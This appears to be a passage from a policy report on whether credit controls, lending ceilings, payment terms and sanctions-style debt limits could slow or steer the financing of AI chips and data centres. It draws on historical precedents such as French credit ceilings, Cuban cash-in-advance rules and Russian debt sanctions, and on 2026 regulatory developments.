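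*Monetary Policy without Interest Rates* (Monnet, 2014) measures their effect by using the central bank's minutes and letters to identify six periods when the bank meant to restrict credit. It then estimates how output and prices moved after each change of policy, controlling for their earlier movements. Industrial production and prices were about 5% lower within 20 months. Changes in the central bank's interest rate had no consistent effect.

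This is stronger evidence than the British or American episodes because it covers six tightenings and relies on what officials intended. It still measures the combined effect of several tools and treats every restrictive period as equally strict. It also measures effects on the whole economy. French banks had to restrain lending generally, whereas a ceiling on AI loans would leave banks free to lend to everyone else, so it would probably affect total output and prices less and could affect AI more.

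Monnet warns against applying the result directly to modern finance. France had a closed and heavily regulated financial system and often used controls on foreign capital to stop borrowers from borrowing abroad. The United States has neither, and much of its GPU lending comes from funds that bank supervisors don't oversee. A ceiling would be more likely to work in a country where the state directs most bank lending. China and India were still using quantity limits when Monnet wrote in 2014.

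The French ceilings also protected established companies. When the Banque de France lifted the limit in June 1965, its governor said that applying one growth rate to all kinds of companies discouraged the more active ones. A single growth limit on AI lending would probably favour Oracle and CoreWeave over new neoclouds.

### Banks reach their own limits in 2026

No government had capped AI lending by late 2026, but banks normally limit how much they lend to one borrower or industry so that a single failure can't ruin them. Regulators also limit a bank's exposure to one borrower. The AI boom pushed several large banks up against these limits, and their response gives some idea of how they would treat a government ceiling.

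The largest example is a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of it to other lenders, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Some banks reportedly tried to sell their share to non-bank buyers at a discount. The slow sale didn't reduce funding for those sites, but it left the banks with less room to lend to the next project.

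Banks had the same problem with smaller loans. The Business Times reported that Crédit Agricole reached its own cap on data-centre lending and tried to sell about $19 million of a loan for a site in Hong Kong. Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, a Swedish summary of another Financial Times report, says that ING and Société Générale tried to sell $800 million of data-centre loans. It adds that investors worried more about new regulation after the Democrats won control of Congress, although the banks had already been selling loans for months.

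### How a bank passes on risk and keeps lending

Suppose a bank may hold at most $10 billion of data-centre loans and has reached that limit. It can sell $2 billion of them to a private-credit fund and make $2 billion of new loans. The bank still holds $10 billion, but data-centre developers now owe $12 billion. If the bank sells a share s of every loan, it can lend $10 billion/(1 − s) in total, or $20 billion if it sells half.

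In a significant risk transfer, the bank keeps the loans and pays investors to cover some of the losses. For example, investors might agree to cover the first $500 million of losses on $5 billion of loans. If the loans lose $800 million, the investors pay $500 million and the bank bears the other $300 million. Morgan Stanley was considering such a deal for its data-centre loans. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital told the Financial Times that data-centre deals were riskier than usual because they depended on a handful of operators and on construction projects that could fail.

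A credit default swap is similar but usually covers one company. The bank pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates it if the company defaults. Suppose a bank has lent Oracle $3 billion and buys $1 billion of protection. If the bank can deduct the swap when measuring its lending against its limit, it records an exposure of $2 billion. It can then lend Oracle another $1 billion, which brings its recorded exposure back to $3 billion, although Oracle owes it $4 billion.

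Arias-Barrera's *Concentration Risk by Architecture* cites a Bank of America executive who said that much of the demand for swaps on hyperscalers came from bank desks trying to preserve room to lend. Trading in swaps on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle reached $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $759 million a year earlier. These trading volumes may include the same risk more than once as it changes hands. They are also small next to the $121 billion of US bonds that the five largest hyperscalers sold in 2025, so swaps probably created much less room for lending than loan sales did.

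Passing on risk also costs money. If a bank sells half of a $100 million loan at 95 cents on the dollar, it loses $2.5 million. To recover that on a loan with an average life of two and a half years, it would have to charge about one percentage point more a year. A neocloud with a good contract could usually afford this. Buyers' own limits are a larger obstacle. The asset manager Voya, for instance, was restricting its holdings tied to large technology companies with long contracts for AI infrastructure. A ceiling on banks would therefore reduce lending most when funds and insurers were already reluctant to take on more.

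A government could close some of these routes by choosing how to count loans. If loans covered by swaps or risk transfers still counted in full, a bank couldn't use those deals to make room for more lending. If the ceiling applied to new loans instead of the loans a bank still held, selling old ones wouldn't make room either. The government would also have to count bank loans to private-credit funds, since a fund can borrow from a bank to buy the loans that the bank has sold.

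Even then, a fund could lend its investors' own money directly to a neocloud, as funds did for CoreWeave in 2023. To stop that, the ceiling would have to cover every kind of lender, as well as bonds and guarantees. The government would then need to divide one limit among thousands of lenders. Setting a minimum deposit on the GPUs would be simpler, because it would apply no matter who made the loan.

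## Cash-in-advance rules and debt limits in trade and sanctions

The closest precedents for using payment terms to keep AI chips from particular foreign buyers are in trade and sanctions policy. From 2001 the United States let Cuba buy American food only if it paid cash or borrowed outside the United States. From 2014 the United States limited how many days of credit Americans could give certain Russian companies. Both rules applied to specific countries or companies, unlike Regulation W and the lending ceilings, which applied to borrowers in general.

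### Cash in advance for Cuba

The United States had banned most trade with Cuba for nearly forty years when Congress passed the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000. The Act let American companies sell farm products to Cuba but barred Americans from financing the sales. In 2001, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, issued a regulation to implement these terms. Cuba could pay cash in advance or finance its purchases through a bank in a third country, as long as the bank was neither Cuban nor a foreign branch of an American bank.

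A third-country bank could provide a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay the seller on receiving the agreed shipping documents. Robert Werner, then OFAC's director, explained that the bank substitutes its own credit for the buyer's (*Testimony of Robert Werner*, 2005). Suppose Cuba's state food importer, Alimport, buys $10 million of American wheat with a letter of credit from a French bank. The bank pays the exporter when it receives the documents, and Alimport has six months to repay the bank. The rule therefore kept American lenders out of the trade without stopping Cuba from borrowing. A chip rule with the same exception would let a Chinese buyer borrow from any willing bank outside China and the United States.

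The Act didn't define "cash in advance". Many exporters shipped the food first and released the ownership documents only after Cuba paid, a practice called cash against documents. Alimport couldn't collect the cargo without paying, so these exporters thought they were complying. OFAC thought the term meant payment before shipment. It didn't notice the difference for about three years, because exporters didn't have to report their sales to it. When OFAC surveyed exporters in 2003, nearly all certified that they were following the rule. Werner said a later review of the replies turned up a handful that described shipping before payment.

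Banks began asking OFAC in 2004 whether exporters to Cuba could use cash against documents. In February 2005, OFAC ruled that the seller or its agent had to receive payment before the goods left the port where they were loaded (*Cuban Assets Control Regulations*, 2005). Exporters had until 24 March to finish shipments on the old terms. Congress overrode the ruling for the 2010 fiscal year by telling OFAC to accept payment at any time before ownership and control passed to the buyer, which restored cash against documents, according to Export Law Blog.

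The dispute over food payments was about a difference of a few days, the time the cargo spent at sea. Paying for a $10 million cargo a week earlier costs about $17,000 at 9% annual interest, or 0.17% of the price. A chip rule would have to define the payment date more carefully, because GPUs can take many months to arrive.

### Lost sales to Cuba

In a study for the Senate, the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, estimated that the American share of Cuba's farm imports would rise from one-third to between one-half and two-thirds if Congress lifted the restrictions (USITC 2007). It also estimated that the financing rules added 2.5–10% to what Cuba paid for American goods. Interest at 9% a year would take about three to thirteen months to add that much, so the 2005 ruling can explain only a small part of the increase. Bank fees and the loss of supplier credit probably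 explain more.

The effect varied greatly by product, as the commission's estimates for lifting only the financing restrictions show.

| Product | US sales with restrictions | Estimated sales without them | US share with restrictions | Estimated share without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | $32 million | $30–31 million | 99% | 99–100% |
| Poultry | $45 million | $51–56 million | 65% | 77–85% |
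| Wheat | $51 million | $68–84 million | 38% | 51–65% |
| Rice | $40 million | $54–83 million | 24% | 33–53% |
| Milk powder | $13 million | $27–54 million | 10% | 22–45% |

Cuba bought nearly all its imported soybeans from the United States despite the restrictions, so easier payment terms would have gained American soybean farmers little. But other countries competed to sell Cuba rice. Agri-Pulse's *ITC report Cuba needs reform for trade to grow* describes a later period when the United States sold Cuba no rice, while countries such as Vietnam offered Cuba cheap credit.

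Advanced GPUs are more like soybeans than rice in that buyers have few good alternatives. Under a cash-in-advance rule, buyers who could raise the money would therefore mostly still buy from Nvidia.

Sales to Cuba also grew quickly under the cash rule. The U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council records $4 million of food sales in 2001, all in December, and $392 million in 2004. Sales fell about 10% in 2005 and slightly again in 2006. USITC says the 2005 ruling "may partially account" for the decline, but also mentions competitors' credit terms and a general fall in Cuban imports. Sales recovered to $438 million in 2007 and about $710 million in 2008, with the ruling still in force. Rising world food prices account for some of that growth, but the figures still give little reason to think that moving the payment date had a lasting effect.

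Cuba's purchases are a noisy measure of the rule's effect because Alimport, the only buyer, considered politics as well as price. It allegedly directed orders to particular American states and congressional districts to build support for normal trade. A Chinese state-owned company could likewise buy fewer American chips for reasons unrelated to payment terms.

The commission's interviews suggest that the rule mattered more to small sellers. Large commodity traders, which made most of the sales, described the extra cost as small, whereas some small exporters and newcomers gave up on Cuba. When the commission studied the subject again in 2016, American businesses mentioned the payment rule more often than any other US restriction on their exports to Cuba, according to the National Law Review. The commission's news release *U.S. Exports of Agricultural, Manufactured Goods to Cuba Could Increase*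 (2016) adds that Cuba's own barriers to trade would remain even if Congress lifted all the American ones.

### Limits on new debt for Russian companies

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States froze the assets of some Russian individuals and companies. It chose a milder measure for many of Russia's largest banks, energy companies and defence companies. Americans could not lend to them, or deal in their new debt, if the term was longer than the limit in the table.

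| Group | From July 2014 | From September 2014 | From November 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 90 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| Energy companies | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Defence companies | No debt limit | 30 days | 30 days |

A 2017 Act of Congress required the last tightening. Americans also couldn't buy new shares in the named banks, though they could buy new shares in companies subject only to the energy or defence limits.

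OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions* defines debt to include bonds, loans, guarantees, letters of credit and the time a supplier gives a customer to pay, even without interest. For goods, the payment period starts when ownership passes. If a bank named in the sanctions took ownership of American servers on 1 December 2017, it had to pay by 15 December.

For a GPU buyer, a 14-day debt limit would be almost the same as cash on delivery. It would ban the five-year loans that neoclouds use, as well as chip makers' guarantees of those loans. Under the sanctions on Russia, companies could still draw on loans that predated them, as long as the terms didn't change. The limits therefore took longer to affect companies that had arranged plenty of credit beforehand.

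OFAC also allowed a lender to make a series of short loans if the borrower repaid each one in full before taking the next and the lender was free to refuse. A company could in principle finance GPUs for five years with about 130 loans of 14 days each, but it would have to raise the whole sum every two weeks, and its lender could refuse to lend again each time. Few companies would buy billions of dollars of hardware on those terms.

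The limits also applied to any company at least half owned by named companies. This ownership rule would not cover an SPV owned by its financiers, even if the SPV bought chips for a named AI developer. But the limits also covered debt issued "for the benefit of" a named company, which would probably include money the SPV borrowed to buy those chips. A chip rule would need similar wording, since other entities often do the borrowing for frontier AI developers.

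American suppliers could break the rule without meaning to lend anything. In August 2015 Haverly Systems, a software company in New Jersey, sent two invoices to the Russian oil company Rosneft. Both were due within 70 days, inside the 90-day limit then in force. Steptoe's *New Jersey Software Company Settles with OFAC for Accepting Late Payments* explains that open payment terms counted as debt. Rosneft paid the first invoice about nine months after Haverly sent it, by which time the unpaid bill had become prohibited debt. Haverly agreed to pay $75,375, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2019). A cautious supplier would respond to such a case by asking for payment upfront, even though the law allows some time to pay.

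### What the sanctions did to their targets

Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, compared companies under American and European sanctions with about 78,000 others in the same countries and industries. Because the comparison was within industries, the 2014 fall in oil prices shouldn't distort the results much. On average, a sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, half the value of its assets and a third of its employees relative to its peers. Its chance of closing also rose by about three percentage points; about 0.8% of its peers closed each year.

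These losses are large, but debt limits didn't cause all of them. The averages also include companies that Americans could hardly deal with because their assets were frozen. If customers switched from sanctioned companies to their peers, the peers' gains would also make the difference between the two groups exceed the sanctioned companies' actual losses.

Ahn and Ludema found that the Russian state protected companies it valued. They combined three official lists into a group of 374 companies important to defence, the economy or the banking system, 40 of which were under sanctions. In *The Sword and the Shield*, a later presentation of the research, Ahn (2022) reports that strategic status cancelled out the average loss of revenue and about half of the losses in assets and jobs. Bank Rossiya, for example, got the sole contract to serve Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market about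 a month after the sanctions began. Another bank, VTB, asked the state for $5.4 billion of capital.

In their model, the government compensates a company whose products it needs, so the state bears the cost of the sanctions instead of the company. Ahn puts the companies' losses at about $95 billion and estimates that strategic companies would have lost another $77 billion without protection. He counts both as costs to Russia, for a total of about $173 billion, or 7.5% of its 2013 economic output. The $77 billion is less certain than it looks because it is based on losses that didn't happen, not on records of government spending.

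A leading Chinese AI developer would be an obvious candidate for this kind of protection. If Beijing replaced its lost credit, the developer could keep buying any chips the United States allowed it to have. The rule would then cost the Chinese government money, which might give the United States some leverage in a negotiation, but it would not deny anyone compute.

Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, compared the targets only with other companies operating in Russia. He found that the sanctions stopped nearly all new foreign borrowing by the targets, yet they shrank by 29% less than companies not under sanctions. Once the large companies could no longer borrow abroad, they borrowed at home. Interest rates rose, and Russian banks favoured the large companies because they looked like safer borrowers in a weak economy. Smaller companies, which had never borrowed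 abroad, were left short of credit.

The two results differ partly because Ahn and Ludema also studied companies outside Russia, which made up about a quarter of their sample. Keerati's result is more useful for judging a debt limit because it shows how the loss of foreign credit affected domestic lending. Keerati finds that government support explains part of the result, but attributes most of it to lenders' ordinary commercial choices. Similarly, if the United States cut off foreign credit to one large Chinese AI company, Chinese banks might lend more to that company and less to its smaller rivals. The country's total purchases could then fall even though the named company kept buying.

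### From cash and carry to Lend-Lease

In November 1939, two months after war began in Europe, the US Congress let countries at war buy American arms on a "cash and carry" basis. Buyers had to take ownership before the goods left the United States, carry them on foreign ships, and pay without borrowing from American lenders. The law applied equally to both sides, but it favoured Britain and France, which had money to spend and could protect ships crossing the Atlantic.

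Britain paid from its gold and dollar reserves and by selling investments in the United States. In December 1940 the prime minister, Winston Churchill, warned President Roosevelt that Britain would soon be unable to pay cash. Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act the following March. The US government then bought weapons, food and other supplies itself and lent, leased or gave them to its allies. The programme provided about $50 billion of aid, most of it to Britain and its empire.

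The cash rule limited what Britain could buy only once its reserves ran low, more than a year after the rule began. By then the American government wanted Britain to have the goods. A control on AI credit could end the same way if the government that imposed it later decided it needed more compute for defence. That government could buy chips and lease them to the companies its own rule had cut off from lenders. A sanctioned company's government could lease chips to it from the start, provided it could get them.

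### The cap on credit to the Soviet Union

In the 1970s the United States limited government lending to its rival, the Soviet Union. The Export-Import Bank, a government agency that helps foreigners buy American goods, had begun lending to the Soviets as relations improved. A law signed in January 1975 capped new loans and guarantees for Soviet purchases at $300 million unless the president sought a higher limit and Congress approved it. A separate trade law made American government credit conditional on the Soviet Union letting its citizens emigrate. Moscow rejected those conditions, so it did not get the $300 million.

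Other countries were willing to lend more. In February 1975 Britain offered the Soviet Union £950 million in export credit, then worth about $2.3 billion, or more than seven times the American cap. France, Italy and Japan also financed exports to the Soviet Union. These governments wanted orders for their own factories and would probably have offered credit anyway, which weakens the evidence that their loans replaced American ones. But Soviet buyers could still get loans, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing business.

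Export credit usually has to be spent on goods made in the lender's country. A Soviet ministry could use British credit to buy British machinery, but not the American machinery it had originally wanted. Ordinary bank loans have no such condition. A Japanese bank could lend a company money for Nvidia chips, so the United States could lose control of the lending while Nvidia kept the sale. To prevent this, American rules would have to limit what Nvidia could accept as payment as well as what American banks could lend.

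### Nvidia's reported terms for H200 chips

In January 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was requiring Chinese buyers of its H200 chips to pay in full when they ordered, with no option to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. Such terms would be a commercial version of a cash-in-advance rule. Nvidia's earlier terms for Chinese customers also included advance payment, but it sometimes accepted a deposit instead of full payment. The Reuters report, carried in The Standard, relied on two unnamed people, and Nvidia denied the terms.

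Nvidia may have wanted such terms because in 2025 it wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the US government suddenly banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Under the reported terms, the buyers rather than Nvidia would have lost money if Beijing refused to let the H200 in.

The risk of losing a prepayment could have cost buyers far more than the interest on it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance of approval and expects to lose whatever it has paid if Beijing says no. At the reported price of about $27,000, paying in full at order raises the average cost of each chip it receives to $33,750. With a nonrefundable 20% deposit, the average is $28,350. If the chance of approval is only 50%, the averages rise to $54,000 and $32,400. A strict prepayment rule could therefore deter even a buyer with plenty of cash if delivery was in real doubt.

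The reported orders for more than 2 million chips do not prove that buyers were undeterred by full prepayment. Reuters reported those orders in December, before it reported the terms, and it didn't say that anyone had paid. When chips are scarce, companies may also order more than they need because they expect to get only some of them. Measuring the effect of prepayment would require comparing how many chips buyers ordered with a deposit to how many the same buyers still wanted when they had to pay in full.

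Sales figures wouldn't necessarily have shown an effect either. Reuters put Nvidia's stock at 700,000 chips, against reported orders for 2 million. If strict terms had driven away orders for 1.3 million chips, Nvidia could still have sold its entire stock. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients* puts the stock at just over 80,000 chips, in which case the terms could have driven away about 96% of the orders without reducing initial sales.

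Beijing's intervention makes the effect of the payment terms even harder to judge. It had already asked some companies to pause their orders while it decided how many Chinese chips they must buy alongside each H200 order. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its sales forecast for the next quarter, which suggests that it wasn't expecting large deliveries. If the orders led to few sales, Beijing's intervention is a better explanation than the payment terms, because a company that isn't allowed to import a chip won't buy it on any terms.

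The buyers were also unusually wealthy. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 chips, which would cost about $5.4 billion at the reported price. They could probably raise that much, whereas a Chinese start-up might struggle to pay for a few thousand chips in advance. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia would accept commercial insurance or a claim on other assets instead of cash in special circumstances. That exception is reasonable for a seller, which only wants to be sure of getting paid, but not for a government that wants to reduce purchases, because a buyer with enough assets to pledge could get the chips first and pay later.

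## Legal powers and current proposals

The US government can already restrict credit for named foreign buyers of AI chips. It would almost certainly need a new law to set a minimum deposit for every buyer in the United States.

| US power | Trigger | Lenders reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Control Act of 1969 | Inflation caused by too much credit | All | Lapsed in June 1982 |
| Margin rules | Borrowing to buy securities | Brokers, banks and others | Chips aren't securities |
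| Bank safety powers | An unsafe or unsound practice | Banks | Funds, bond investors and sound loans |
| Bank lending limits | Too much credit to one borrower | Banks | No cap on lending to AI as a whole |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Purely domestic deals |
| Outbound investment rules | Investment in certain Chinese technology companies | American investors | Ordinary loans |
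| General Prohibition Ten | Knowledge of an export violation | Anyone who finances the goods | Lawful purchases |

### Borrowers in the United States

The Credit Control Act, which President Carter used in 1980, came closest to a general power over lending for AI, because it could have covered investment funds as well as banks.

If Congress revived the old credit-control law to slow AI, it would need to change the law's trigger, for example to a threat to public safety. According to *The Federal Reserve's Forgotten Credit Mandate*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, the president first had to find under the old law that controls were needed against inflation "generated by the extension of credit in an excessive volume". Concern that AI was advancing too fast would not have supported that finding. A president might have made it by blaming AI borrowing for rising prices, but the case for the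 controls would have weakened as soon as inflation fell.

Roosevelt's legal basis for Regulation W is no longer available, because in 1977 Congress limited that part of the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime. President Truman considered going further and using that Act or the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 to make banks lend only under Treasury regulations. The 1933 provision is still in the US Code and lets the Treasury restrict the business of Federal Reserve member banks during an emergency proclaimed by the president. Congress wrote it to deal with bank runs, so using it to restrict data-centre loans at healthy banks would invite a lawsuit. The provision also wouldn't affect private-credit funds.

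The Federal Reserve's margin power covers only credit for buying securities, so the Federal Reserve couldn't use it to set the deposit on a server. A higher margin requirement on AI companies' shares might make it slightly harder for a neocloud to raise money for a deposit by selling stock.

Bank supervisors have more discretion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have the same power over other banks. A supervisor might object to a five-year loan secured by chips that a customer has agreed to use for only three years. It would have much less reason to object to a loan like IREN's, which pays for equipment that Microsoft has promised to use for five years. Supervisors applying this standard would therefore allow many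 of the loans that finance the most compute, and would mainly stop loans to small companies with weak contracts.

The test may also have become harder to apply broadly. In 2026 the OCC codified what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice, one of several changes meant to focus supervision on material financial risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026).

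Lending limits generally cap a national bank's loans to one borrower at 15% of the bank's capital, plus another 10% if readily marketable collateral, such as traded securities, covers the extra amount. GPUs don't qualify as such collateral. The cap applies to each borrower separately, so a bank with $100 billion of capital could lend $15 billion to one neocloud and another $15 billion to the next.

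Under these limits, examiners can treat separate borrowers as one if their loans depend on the same source of repayment and neither has other income to cover its debt. Two SPVs whose only income is rent from Anthropic might meet that test. The law also lets the OCC set different limits for particular classes of loans, so the agency could perhaps lower the 15% limit for loans secured on GPUs. That is probably the closest thing to an existing power over AI lending, though it would cover only the banks the OCC oversees.

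### Foreign buyers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president much more freedom when the buyer is foreign. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat largely from abroad, the government can restrict payments, credit and dealings in property. The government used this Act to impose the debt limits on Russian companies. A similar order could forbid Americans from giving a named Chinese AI developer more than 14 days to pay.

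The Act covers only transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals, so the president couldn't use it to regulate an American fund's loan to an American neocloud for Nvidia servers. If the fund had a foreign investor, government lawyers might argue that the Act applied, but they would still have to explain what foreign threat the loan posed. That would be difficult if the real aim was to slow American AI.

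Since January 2025, the US Treasury's outbound investment rules have barred some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and required investors to report others. They bar investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, among others. The rules cover shares, convertible debt and joint ventures, but they cover a loan only if it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of the profits or a say in appointing the board. An American fund that can't buy shares in a Chinese developer may therefore still be able to lend it money for servers, unless another rule forbids the deal.

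General Prohibition Ten is the export rule that applies most directly to lenders. It forbids anyone to finance, sell, store or service goods covered by US export controls while knowing that a violation involving them has happened or is about to happen. Being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowledge, and the government can infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to look at the facts.

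Suppose a bank in Singapore agrees to lend $200 million for servers that a local company says it will run in Malaysia. After paying out half, the bank receives shipping papers showing that the servers are going to an unlicensed buyer in China. If the bank pays out the rest, it may violate the rule even though it never handled the hardware. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

If the sale is legal, General Prohibition Ten doesn't limit how the buyer pays. A Chinese company with a licence to buy H200s could borrow the full price and repay it over five years. Commerce's export-control bureau already puts conditions on licences, so the simplest way to make Chinese buyers pay in full before shipment would probably be to add that requirement to their licences.

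The US government has already linked access to chips with money, though its aim was to attract investment. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the United Arab Emirates government and approved Emirati companies buy AI chips without a licence for each purchase. The department tied this to Emirati commitments to invest in American AI infrastructure (Yu 2026, *The AI Race Beyond Chips*).

### Britain, the European Union and China

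Britain could probably limit bank lending for AI faster than the United States could. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for "taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks", according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It can order regulators to restrict mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income or the value of the home, and to make banks hold more capital against property loans. Adding chip loans to those powers would take a Treasury order approved by Parliament, but not a new Act. The committee can also recommend a limit to the bank regulator, which must comply or explain why it won't. In either case, the committee would have to justify the limit on grounds of financial risk. British action would do little on its own, since most of the large loans for frontier compute have come from American banks and funds.

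EU law generally limits a bank's exposure to one client to 25% of its core capital. National authorities can require banks to hold more capital against risks in a particular sector. EU governments can also use sanctions to ban loans to named foreign companies, if they all agree. Requiring a minimum deposit from every European chip buyer would need new legislation.

China's regulators could cap bank lending to data centres within weeks. They could do this with a notice instead of a new law, as they did when they capped property loans at 40% of total lending for the largest banks from 2021. But Beijing has so far wanted more AI infrastructure, so it is more likely to use its influence over banks to increase lending.

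### Warnings and limits

Bank supervisors have often criticised AI lending, but none of the British or American warnings described here came with a cap on it, and lenders can ignore a warning. In the 1920s the Federal Reserve wrote to every bank it supervised to say that the growth of lending for share speculation was inconsistent with the law. *The Federal Reserve's Forgotten Credit Mandate* calls the letter a failure. Even if the banks had complied, most of the lending would have been unaffected, because by 1929 they supplied only about a quarter of the money borrowed to buy shares.

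In mid-November 2026, the OCC warned banks that financing the AI build-out exposed them to losses from opaque funding arrangements, hardware that loses value quickly and opposition to data centres, according to Hill (2026) in Law360. A terms control would address much the same dangers. But the OCC also judged credit risk at the banks it oversees to be modest overall, and reported that their profits were at a level not seen in more than two decades. This gives it little reason to stop them lending.

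A second OCC document from the same month, the "Super Intelligence" framework of 4 November, covers AI tools that banks use themselves, not loans to AI companies. It explains how examiners should assess those tools and adds no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

The Federal Reserve has mostly promised to monitor the risks from AI companies' borrowing, as two of its governors did in November 2025, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). In March 2026 it proposed to make some of this lending cheaper. FindKnowDo's *FRB To Require Detailed Reporting On Nonbank Lenders* describes a plan to reduce the risk weight, which determines how much capital a bank must hold against a loan, from 100% to 65% for loans to companies that the bank rates as investment grade. In the earlier example, doubling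 the capital raised the interest rate the bank needed by 0.8 percentage points, so a 35% reduction would lower that rate by about 0.28 points.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defends the plan as a way to stop rules from artificially pushing borrowers toward nonbank lenders. This is a reasonable response to leakage, and hyperscalers would be among the borrowers who benefit. But it also means American policy on bank capital is moving in the opposite direction from a charge on AI loans.

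The Bank of England has been more explicit about AI debt, but it announced looser capital rules alongside each of its last three financial stability reports.

| Report | Warning about AI finance | Change in bank rules |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | If asset prices fell, losses on lending could increase risks to the financial system | First cut in bank capital requirements since 2008 |
| July 2026 | AI companies' use of credit markets had grown rapidly | Proposal to lower one requirement by about 0.2 percentage points for large domestic banks |
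| November 2026 | Financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" | Plans for a further cut of 0.3 points |

The November cut would free around £100 billion of lending capacity, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. Little of this is likely to pay for GPUs, because the change targets lenders that do most of their business in Britain. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* quotes a deputy governor, Katharine Braddick, calling resilience to a turn against AI "a very live part of our supervision".

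The Bank of England thinks British banks could survive a fall in AI investment, so it sees no need to prevent the investment. In July it also found little evidence that AI companies were crowding other borrowers out of credit markets, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Such crowding out would have been an economic reason to cap AI loans, separate from the dangers of AI. The Bank is willing to consider limits elsewhere. Its governor said in December 2025 that officials were exploring ways to cap hedge funds' bets on government bonds, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

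### The senators' request

On 22 January 2026, four senators led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking him to investigate debt connected to AI. Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that looks for threats to the financial system. The senators worry that AI companies could default and set off a wider crisis (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They don't argue in the letter that AI itself is dangerous or should develop more slowly.

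The senators cite forecasts that the industry will spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028, with about $1.6 trillion coming from outside sources, including $800 billion from private-credit funds and $200 billion from bond issues. If those forecasts are right, controls on bank loans alone would miss well over half of the outside money.

The senators asked the council to work with the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that can compel financial companies to hand over data, and to use its own powers against any risks it found. The council can put a large non-bank lender under Federal Reserve supervision if that lender's failure could threaten the financial system, and it can recommend stricter standards to other regulators. This may be the best existing way to bring a private-credit fund under closer control, but it would be slow, and the council would have to justify the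 step separately for each lender.

The senators asked for confirmation by 13 February. Treasury never gave it, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The bill, introduced in June, would require the Office of Financial Research to collect figures on lenders' and investors' exposure to chip makers, data centres, cloud companies and AI developers. The council would then publish a report and recommend action.

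The bill wouldn't limit any loan, but it could help a later government impose a ceiling, because regulators need to know who is lending before they can divide a ceiling among lenders. It would be less useful for a deposit rule, which needs records of each chip purchase and who paid for it.

### Protecting savers and preparing for a crash

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls for safeguards to protect people's savings in *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*. These would stop pension funds and other important institutional investors from holding speculative securities linked to data centres. Its options include forced sales, stricter duties for fund managers and fuller reporting. The effect on AI would depend on which option Congress chose. Forced sales would remove some buyers of data-centre debt and raise interest rates for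 developers, whereas reporting might change very little.

AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* proposes that the government bar public companies from using special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) to hide data-centre investments, or fully investigate the terms of these deals. Under a ban, Meta would have to show the debt for its Louisiana site in its accounts. It might pay slightly more to borrow, but it could still build. CoreWeave's SPVs exist largely to give lenders a claim on the machines, so a ban on hidden debt needn't affect them.

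In *After the AI Crash*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) urges Congress to prepare now for a possible financial crisis. He argues that Congress rushed its response to the 2008 crisis and missed the chance for larger reforms. He proposes banning "circular equity financing", in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products, if the practice helps cause a crash. He expects some of the money to return to AI through ordinary investors with more diverse holdings, so that one company's failure would do less damage.

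This proposal overlaps with a ban on vendor financing but has a different purpose. It would apply only after a crash, when chip makers would probably have stopped making most of these investments anyway. Ramzanali also wants the government to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and to keep funding AI research that companies drop. Those measures would keep the machines running, which would work against any effort to slow AI.

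### Finance as a tool of foreign policy

Yu, a finance scholar at New York University, wants governments to use investment alongside export policy to influence who controls computing power abroad. He argues that an export licence only allows a company to buy chips, while financing and operating contracts determine whether anyone builds the data centre and who can use it.

His best example of a payment control is a $1 billion data-centre project in Kenya involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. It stalled over guaranteed payments for its capacity and the amount of power it needed. No export rule had blocked the project. The lack of a payment guarantee seems to have helped stall it, although the power problem might have done so anyway.

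He proposes that governments ask three questions about a foreign project: who can use the computing power, and whether anyone can verify this; whether the project could survive lower demand or higher costs than expected; and who controls the data, operating standards and terms of exit. A lender could address the first question by making audits of the users a condition of the loan. That would help a government keep compute from a particular company without stopping the whole project.

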